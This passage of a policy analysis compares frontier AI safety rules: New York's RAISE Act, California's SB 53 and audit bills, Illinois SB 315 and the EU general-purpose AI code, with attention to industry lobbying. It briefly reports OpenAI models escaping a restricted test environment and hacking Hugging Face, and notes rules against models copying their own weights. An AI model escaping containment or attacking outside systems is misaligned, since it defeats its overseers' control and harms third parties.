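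Both men had an interest in presenting the compromise as a win, but the reporting supports part of their account. Days earlier, City & State had described a stalemate, with a veto likely unless Hochul changed her position, so the 72-hour deadline and the new office were probably real concessions. The claim that the law is the "strongest in the country" is harder to accept because it lacks whistleblower protections. Berman and Oberfield concluded that New York's law does not go substantively further than California's, but that underrates the new office, whose importance will depend on the rules it makes.

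### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls this pattern "reverse federalism". In his July 2026 post, Lehane wrote that states should pass laws that "mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. Usually, Washington sets a standard and the states work within it. Lehane also describes states as laboratories of democracy, a common phrase for their freedom to try different policies, but he applies it to subjects "beyond frontier safety", such as protecting young people and teaching AI skills. On frontier safety, he warns that extra provisions lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws.

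Lehane credits New York with showing that states could share California's approach. That is a largely accurate description of the result. The two states now use the same definitions, the same revenue threshold and nearly the same framework, and Hochul and Tech:NYC both spoke of a common standard when they explained why.

Lehane's account leaves out New York's legislature. Bores and Gounardes wrote their bill before SB 53 contained any duties on developers. Their colleagues passed a different, stricter bill than California's, and legislative leaders then refused to simply copy California's law. The states converged because New York's governor could threaten a veto. Lehane also says California, New York and Illinois have aligned on three core elements, including independent audits, but neither California nor New York requires those audits.

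When states pass similar laws, the strictest version of a rule can also become the national standard without anyone deciding that it should. New York's act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, which in practice includes every major commercial model. A developer that must tell New York about an incident within 72 hours gains little from having 15 days to tell California. New York has in effect set the national deadline for reporting incidents, and a third state could shorten it again. This helps explain why a company that favours state laws would worry about small additions to them.

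New York's law adds less where it is identical to California's. Lapowsky noted that the largest developers already had to meet these requirements in California, so copying them mainly gave New York's Attorney General the power to punish violations as well. That has some value if California's Attorney General is slow or unwilling to act, but the public learns nothing new about the companies' models.

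### Lobbying and copying

The clearest sign of direct pressure on New York's text appeared before the governor's rewrite. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly audit by an independent third party and publication of the auditor's report. It also protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported serious dangers, even if the company was obeying the law. By June, the bill no longer contained any of these provisions.

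The influence of California's SB 53 cannot explain these deletions. SB 53 had no audit clause that spring, so New York was not following a California decision to drop one. SB 53 also already protected whistleblowers, so deleting those protections made New York's bill less like it. CSIS reports that the audit requirement "faced fierce opposition", which suggests lobbying, although it does not name the opponents. CSIS wrongly places the removal in the version Hochul signed, since the bill that legislators passed in June already had no audit requirement.

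The penalties also changed. In March the maximum was 5 per cent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and 15 per cent for later violations. The June bill replaced these percentages with fixed sums of $10 million and $30 million, which are equivalent for a developer that had spent $200 million. For one that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation would have fallen from $50 million to $10 million. The change favoured the biggest spenders, though fixed sums are also simpler to enforce, and no explanation for the change was published.

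The December rewrite of the RAISE Act took its wording from California's SB 53, and some of that wording had come from industry. California business groups had asked for three of SB 53's exemptions, including the one for publicly available information. All three are now in New York's law, and nobody had to lobby for them in Albany. Concessions that companies win in one state can therefore spread to another, whatever the second state's reasons for copying.

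Hochul decided to copy California's law, and the evidence that companies influenced her is good but circumstantial. Industry groups asked for closer alignment with California, and within weeks she proposed almost exactly that. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), based on a copy of her proposal, reported that the proposal would remove key provisions the industry opposed. But a governor who disliked the June bill for her own reasons would also have found California's statute convenient, because another large state had already negotiated it and another Democratic governor had signed it.

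Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that Hochul's draft ignored those preferences. The sources were critics of the draft and Tech:NYC declined to comment, so the claim is uncertain. If it is right, it complicates the lobbying explanation, because Hochul went further than the state's own technology lobby had asked. A company lobbyist editing the June bill clause by clause would probably have kept the parts that suited the industry. Replacing the whole text looks more like the work of an office that wanted a finished law quickly and had heard from many companies that they could accept SB 53.

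## Which company practices became commitments in the EU's general-purpose AI code?

Independent experts wrote the EU's general-purpose AI code, published on 10 July 2025. It has the same basic structure as the companies' safety frameworks, but it also commits signatories to outside evaluation and fast incident reports, which go well beyond what most companies had promised.

### A voluntary code for binding duties

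The duties themselves come from the AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). ("Provider" is the Act's word for roughly what American laws call a developer.) Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train.

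The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, and the code supplies it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed as adequate for showing compliance. Signatories are supposed to get less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act and must show compliance in some other way. This gives the code more force than the Seoul commitments, which had no law behind them.

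The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2027 as the start of enforcement for models already on the market when the duties began. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The fine is for breaking the Act, so breaking a commitment in the code matters mainly as evidence that a provider has broken the Act.

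### The drafting

Thirteen experts led the drafting of the code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chose them from independent specialists who had expressed interest. Three of the four working groups wrote the safety and security chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the three drafts before the final version to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025.

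The code became shorter during drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The chairs also left key performance indicators out of the third draft and told participants not to expect them in the final version. Merging commitments does not necessarily weaken them, but the law firm Paul, Weiss concluded in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the final text had less detail on what a risk assessment framework should contain and relied more on general principles.

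About 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the code. They could comment at working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The European Commission justified this by calling providers "the main addressees of the Code".

### The dispute over access

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German partner LobbyControl, focuses on those workshops. It is based on leaked lobby papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported guest list. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions in advance through an online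 platform, voted on one another's questions, and could not unmute themselves. Sources said the AI Office had promised to circulate the minutes of the provider workshops but did not. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the complaint. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted in Kroet's (2025) *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of workshops for providers only. The Commission could more plausibly have defended treating providers differently, since companies that must carry out a test know things about it that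 others don't, and Google had complained privately that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

Later complaints concerned access to the unpublished final text. In June 2025, Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* claimed that leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. After publication, members of the European Parliament, including the German conservative Axel Voss, asked how the Commission had safeguarded due process if "most providers reportedly received the full text" in draft while Parliament was not consulted. Their letter is quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

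The campaigners also objected to Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone was a Microsoft and Amazon partner, Accenture had bought Intellera, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying corporate members of CEPS. Euronews (2025) reported that the two groups took the matter to the EU Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration. Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising comments can affect which ones the drafters notice, but none of this evidence shows that the consultants distorted anything. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest, though they might be politically problematic.

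On balance, the campaigners proved unequal access. Whether the access changed the text is a separate question, which requires a comparison of the drafts.

### What the companies were already doing

In April 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues published the most systematic comparison of the code with company practice. For each measure in the third draft's 16 safety commitments, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and model cards, for relevant passages. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. They did not claim that these companies complied, since a passage can be relevant to a measure and still fall far short of it. For example, a company's statement that it consults outside experts is relevant to external evaluation, even if the company picks the experts and does not publish their findings.

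Some of this practice was also very recent. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with published frameworks in September 2024, and 13 others that had promised them in Seoul. Many of the documents available to Stelling and colleagues therefore existed partly because governments had asked for them. The same paper credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and grew out of ARC Evals, with a crucial role in popularising the idea. Non-profits and governments had thus helped to create the industry practice that the code's drafters found in 2025.

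The table compares the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) with the voluntary practice described earlier.

| Subject | Earlier company practice | Commitment in the code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published frameworks; Seoul pledge | Create, follow and update one; give the regulator an unredacted copy | Same document, more oversight |
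| Risk thresholds | AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's risk grades, Critical Capability Levels | Measurable tiers for each risk, with a safety margin | Close match, with the margin spelled out |
| Decision to proceed | Anthropic's pause, OpenAI's ceilings, Seoul's "in the extreme" pledge | Proceed only if the provider finds the risks acceptable | Close match |
| Model evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities, summarised in system cards | State-of-the-art tests, with methods and sample outputs sent to the regulator | Stricter |
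| External evaluation | At the company's discretion | Required, with two exceptions | Much stricter |
| Security | Safeguards that rise with a model's abilities | Named attackers to defend against and a list of measures | Similar approach, more detail |
| Incident reports | No common timetable | First report within 2 to 15 days | New |
| Publication | Full frameworks and system cards, with redactions | Summaries, only where necessary for managing risk | Weaker |

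### Frameworks and risk tiers

The code most resembles company documents in its safety frameworks and risk tiers. Article 55 mentions neither, so the drafters must have found them elsewhere. Under the code, a provider defines tiers for each systemic risk by what a model can do, and at least one tier must describe capabilities the model does not yet have. The provider also describes the safeguards each tier would require, much as Anthropic had done with its AI Safety Levels.

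Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked nearly the same four, with persuasion in place of manipulation, which is another sign of borrowing. The overlap does not prove copying, because the Act's recital 110, a passage explaining the purpose of the rules, already mentions weapons, cyber abilities and loss of control. But the code kept manipulation even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, three months before the final text, so a signatory may have to assess a risk that it has dropped from its own framework.

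The code also requires providers to add a safety margin that accounts for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that users get around. Suppose a company considers a model unacceptable once it solves 60 per cent of a set of biology tasks. If better prompting might raise a model's score by 15 points, the company can't treat one that scores 55 per cent as safely below that threshold.

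A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory writes, justifies and applies the acceptance criteria itself, whereas under the comparable ban in New York's June bill, a court would have decided what risk was unreasonable. The AI Office sees the signatory's reasoning and can challenge it, which neither California nor New York provides for as explicitly.

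### Evaluations and outside evaluators

Before a model goes on the market, the provider must send the AI Office a Model Report, which resembles a system card but contains much more. The provider must justify its decision to release the model, list the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples could show the AI Office that a test was badly run when a summary score might not. For example, if a model refused half the questions and the provider counted the refusals as failures, the score would make the model look less capable than it is.

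The code goes furthest beyond company practice in requiring independent evaluators. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's own staff, whereas the Seoul commitments and SB 53 require only disclosure about outside evaluation. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, and the code suggests that 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations.

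A provider can avoid this in two ways. It can show that it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Or it can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that predates the code and was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the code's full assessment, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This second exception spares providers from repeating expensive tests on minor models.

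After release, providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 working days. These evaluators test models rather than check whether the company keeps to its framework or the law. The code calls for independent audits of that compliance only "as appropriate".

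### Security

Like Anthropic's 2023 policy, the code lets providers phase in protections as a model's abilities grow. It also specifies the attackers they must be able to stop, including a team of about ten professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Apart from the currency, this description almost repeats an attacker category in a report on securing model weights by the think tank RAND, and the code cites that report elsewhere. Such specific numbers are good evidence that the code's drafters copied the description from RAND.

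Signatories must keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt them, limit and check who has access, and run background checks on relevant staff, or take other measures that achieve the same objectives. The chapter's definition of insider threats includes AI models themselves, so signatories must also try to prevent a model from copying its own weights out of the company. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one anybody can download, since stealing it would be of little use to a thief.

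### Incidents and responsibilities

The requirement to report incidents came from the Act, but the code sets the deadlines. A provider has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Follow-up reports are due every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

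Some of these deadlines are stricter than New York's 72 hours, and others are looser. The code allows 15 days, California's general deadline, only for the last category. The definition of an incident makes a bigger difference than the deadlines. The code counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident immediately, even if nobody has been hurt, while California's SB 53 does not.

The code also divides responsibility within the company. The executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or products, and somebody else must assure the board that the system works. In its 2025 proposal, Anthropic asked for one named officer. According to the summary of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. AI companies were therefore probably not their main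 source.

The code requires less than the leading companies were already doing in only one area, publication. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Regulators get far more information than in California, but the public may get less.

### What the companies resisted

Meta told officials in early 2025 that the second draft of the code was "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Google and Microsoft sent member states papers with similar complaints. In identical wording, both companies asked for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the risks that every provider had to assess to a list of optional ones. The third draft included that change.

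This is the best evidence that lobbying altered the safety chapter, because the two companies made a specific request and the change followed. Their identical wording shows that they coordinated or shared a source, such as a trade association's paper, but not why the chairs agreed. The chairs might have reached the same conclusion from the Act, which defines a systemic risk as specific to the most advanced abilities. Much weaker software can also discriminate. However, recital 110 names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to consider.

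The final text partly reversed the change. Providers must now compile a list of possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, and decide which of them are systemic. They can't skip the subject of discrimination, as they might have under the third draft, but they can still conclude that it is not a systemic risk.

A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies also resisted external evaluation, but that they opposed the copyright chapter much more strongly. The external evaluation requirement survived. In the copyright chapter, the third draft replaced several firm duties with promises of reasonable efforts.

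The industry still had objections to the code. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association's European office acknowledged in IAPP's report that the safety measures had become more streamlined, but still called the code overly prescriptive and beyond the Act's scope. The association had made similar complaints about SB 53 as part of the CalChamber coalition. It had more reason to make them in Europe, because the code prescribes methods and SB 53 mostly does not.

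### Who signed

By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. xAI said at the time that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code were harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach.

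Meta refused to sign the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page about the drafting. Meta argued publicly that the code went beyond the AI Act and would stifle innovation. Its top lobbyist had already said that the company would not sign without significant changes. Meta had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, so its refusal did not come from an objection in principle to such frameworks.

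The Seoul agreement was unenforceable, while a regulator oversees the EU code. Of the sixteen companies in the original Seoul agreement, only eight have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed part of it. The other seven are G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Some of them may have no model in Europe that is powerful enough for the safety chapter to matter.

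Providers had bargaining power during the drafting because they could refuse to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to offer them enough to sign. No American company could refuse SB 53 in this way, because it applies to large frontier developers whether they agree or not.

### Enforcement since August 2026

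The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The AI Office can follow up by evaluating a model itself.

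In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made enforcement uncertain. The code is broader, because its signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release, and to report serious cyberattacks within five days. OpenAI had therefore probably promised more than the Act required, but the Commission could not fine it for breaking commitments that went beyond the Act.

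The same newsletter reported that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit, and that Voss was dissatisfied with enforcement. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, although the staffing figure comes from the Times. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these accounts mentions a fine.

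The Commission has so far clarified the code instead of rewriting it. The October 2026 report on internal responsibilities gives providers a checklist for the part its summary describes as most in need of clarification. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the code consistently, so providers still have a separate forum to discuss with the regulator what their commitments mean.

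## Why did the state laws of 2026 add outside audits, and did companies ask for them?

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. On 9 September, Governor Newsom signed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules for AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. There is no public evidence that an AI company initiated any of the three bills. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill before it reached the governor. OpenAI endorsed the California bills only after the Legislature had passed them.

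### What Illinois requires

SB 315 closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its sponsors were Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech. Didech preferred a federal law but thought the pace of the technology had left states "no choice but to step in", as IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line* reported.

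Starting in 2028, a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the act, and must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis that compares the two states, lists what the auditor must report: whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and an assessment of the company's internal controls. The report must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the whole report, while the public gets a high-level summary on the developer's website.

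The Illinois act requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the auditor mostly checks whether a company did what it promised. If a framework commits a developer to test whether each model can help someone make pathogens and to have two executives review the results, the auditor checks that the tests and the review took place, not whether the tests were any good or the model is safe. The EU code's outside evaluators test the model itself. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the Illinois audit "relatively modest" because of this limit, and warns that vague promises, which are already hard for a state to enforce, cannot be meaningfully audited.

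SB 315 also has an equivalence clause, which lets compliance with other rules count as compliance with the act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must list any federal rules at least as strict as its own on incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits. If Congress required a similar audit, developers could avoid being audited twice. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

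MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* attributes the Illinois audit requirement to developments near the end of the legislative session. The requirement was in the bill by 20 May, when a representative of TechNet, a technology trade association, told a committee that Illinois would be making private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators then amended the bill to clarify auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of confidential information. They also postponed a starting date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that the amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the emergency management agency, but did not specify who had asked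 for which change. The Senate approved the bill by 52 votes to 5, and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 began as a way to protect AI companies from lawsuits in exchange for outside certification. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote it, and Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored it. Under the first version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence. A defendant who proved the product was certified would have won even if the defendant had been negligent, but not if the misconduct was intentional.

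The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) uses the example of a certified system for self-driving cars to illustrate the problem. A company buys the system, notices serious safety faults, and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. Staff also thought the liability shield would give companies a reason not to look for dangers, since not knowing about them would help them show they had not caused harm intentionally.

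McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would then have assumed that the developer had taken due care unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. The presumption would have protected only the developer, so the family in the example could still have sued the company that ran the cars. Later versions of the bill contained less and less.

| Version of SB 813 | Who designates the assessors | What an assessed company gains in court |
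|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A defence against any claim short of intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney General | A presumption that the developer took due care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No protection among the listed provisions |
| Amendments of July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |
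| Enacted in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The same sentence |

It is slightly unclear when the presumption was removed. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) omits the presumption from the January provisions but still mentions it in an estimate of court costs that staff probably carried over from an earlier analysis.

The surviving sentence gives companies very little protection. A company can tell a jury that it had an audit, but the jury can still find it negligent. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the sentence's exact meaning unclear but suggests that a court may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original shield, had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards. The final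 text is close to what they described as existing law.

The rest of the bill shrank too. Under the January 2026 version, the assessors, by then called independent verification organisations, would still certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. Under the July version, a seven-member commission would write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a higher one for best practice. The enacted law includes neither certificates nor a commission. It requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating auditors, and no developer has to use one.

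Many of these changes match what trade associations had requested. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the Attorney General lacked technical expertise, and later that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry. TechNet wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies and complained that industry was underrepresented. The enacted text requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. No published document identifies who asked for the last round of amendments, so the resemblance is only suggestive evidence of the associations' influence. Cost, or a wish to avoid another veto, could also explain why the commission was dropped.

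Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the Legislature presented SB 813 to him on 8 September and that he approved it the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* dates the signing to Tuesday, 8 September, a day early, perhaps because the bill reached him that day.

### The register of auditors

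Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, wrote AB 1405. It covers audits of the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or carry out these audits in California. SB 813 offers an optional further credential to auditors who can show expertise in assessing risk.

The bill had a similar purpose from the start. In April 2025, it would have set up an enrolment process and a public list for auditors who carried out legally required audits. According to Mondaq, the enacted version also bars auditors from having an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, reviewing their own earlier work, or assigning someone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past year. They must keep their reports for ten years, describe each audit's limitations,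 and state whether the company followed its own safety standards. The state can strike off an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General.

California has regulated auditors of frontier developers without requiring the developers to have audits. It does require them for companion chatbots. On 10 September, Newsom signed SB 1119, which makes operators of those chatbots undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

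### When the companies took a position

| Measure | Position | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic raised concerns, then supported it | During drafting |
| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI supported it by 27 May 2026 | By final passage |
| California SB 53 | OpenAI asked for stricter rules on 21 August 2026 | Before any known amendment |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | OpenAI endorsed both on 9 September 2026 | After passage |
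| California SB 1119, on children and chatbots | OpenAI supported it shortly before 9 September 2026 | Late in the process |
| California AB 1864, on screening gene-synthesis orders | OpenAI endorsed it on 9 September 2026 | After passage |

Anthropic came closest to asking for audits. In March 2024, it argued in an essay for third-party testing of AI systems and predicted that the law would eventually require some form of it, but it wanted industry, government and academia to experiment first. It did not ask for audits in its July 2025 blueprint. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks had arrived and that the law should require outside testing of the most powerful models. The framework Anthropic published with his essay would require developers to engage an evaluator to examine the models, independently assess the risks and publish a review.

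This is a stronger check than the one in Illinois, but Anthropic proposed it after the Illinois legislature had finished. OpenAI's frontier safety blueprint, which also calls for independent audits, came out in June as well. Neither document can have been the source of the audit clause, although either company could have suggested audits privately. Anthropic did demonstrably influence the details.

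How OpenAI came to support SB 315 is less clear. MultiState says that "a key voice in the debate" suddenly changed its position and backed the effort, but does not name it. OpenAI fits the description, since it had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but this is an inference. Nine days after Pritzker signed SB 315, OpenAI's Lehane included audits among his core elements for state laws, but cautioned that states should not conduct highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

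In September, Lehane (2026) changed the emphasis in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI still preferred that Congress require technical assessments, but it would support SB 813 in the meantime because California could help establish the rules. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not previously endorsed some of the four bills, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. By then, the Senate had held its final vote on SB 813 and the bill was before Newsom, so an endorsement could have discouraged a veto but could not have affected the wording.

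The same post claims that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. The company did come to support the bill, but *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it lobbied against it in 2025. OpenAI also backs the independent audits in a bill under consideration in Massachusetts. However, The Next Web pointed out that the company had said nothing about a proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, including the power to suspend an AI company's operations in the state.

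The August request is the clearest case of a company asking for a rule before legislators had written one. On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team posted on LinkedIn that SB 53 should make developers monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and should require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These duties would have gone further than SB 53, which mainly makes companies describe their precautions. The request did not include audits, and it came only ten days before the legislative session ended.

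Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expanded rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would struggle with the cost. OpenAI had made a similar argument to Newsom a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state requirements. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between these views. His concern depends on which developers the rules would cover. Rules confined to companies with revenues above $500 million would not burden a start-up, but legislators could later extend them to smaller companies.

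### Why the audit clause passed in 2026

Advocates had wanted audits for years. Besides the clause that SB 53 lost in 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection identified audit provisions that had disappeared from bills on healthcare AI and companion chatbots, as well as one in an early version of a children's chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed. Committee staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and by what standards. They relied partly on a letter from trade associations that described the AI auditing industry as virtually non-existent. SB 813 and AB 1405, both before the Legislature by the spring of 2025, were an attempt to remove that obstacle, though the Chamber of Commerce then opposed SB 813's method.

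This long campaign explains why audits were proposed in 2026, but not why Illinois accepted them when California and New York had not. Advocates wanted them just as much in 2025. The delayed start of Illinois's audits can't be the reason either, because the audits proposed in California's SB 53 would not have begun until 2030, two years after those in Illinois.

The companies' new position is a better explanation. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress all opposed SB 315 because it required audits, but NYU Stern's account stresses that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them. Legislators could vote for the audit requirement knowing that two of the companies it would bind had accepted it. The governor's attitude probably mattered too. Pritzker said on the evening of the final vote that he looked forward to signing the bill, whereas Newsom had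 vetoed SB 1047, which required audits, and Hochul had wanted a narrower law than the one New York's legislature passed. There are too few cases to tell how much of the difference came from the companies and how much from the governor.

The AI security incidents of summer 2026 came too late to affect Illinois's law. The legislature passed the bill in May, and Pritzker signed it five days before the attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Amodei's call for mandatory testing also came before the incidents. In California, the incidents may have helped a weakened bill through its last stages. The Senate had first passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7, and on 30 August it accepted the Assembly's changes by 37 to 0. However, the bill had by then lost its commission, so senators had less to disagree about.

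The incidents had a more visible effect on what followed. OpenAI made its request about SB 53 a month after disclosing the attack. On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that moved up the deadlines for carrying out SB 813 and AB 1405 by about a year. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend whether independent assessors should work inside frontier developers, whether they should verify safety frameworks, and whether companies should have to report a loss of control over a model. If California decides to have assessors verify safety frameworks, it will bring back something like the audit it dropped in 2025.

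### Who pays the auditor

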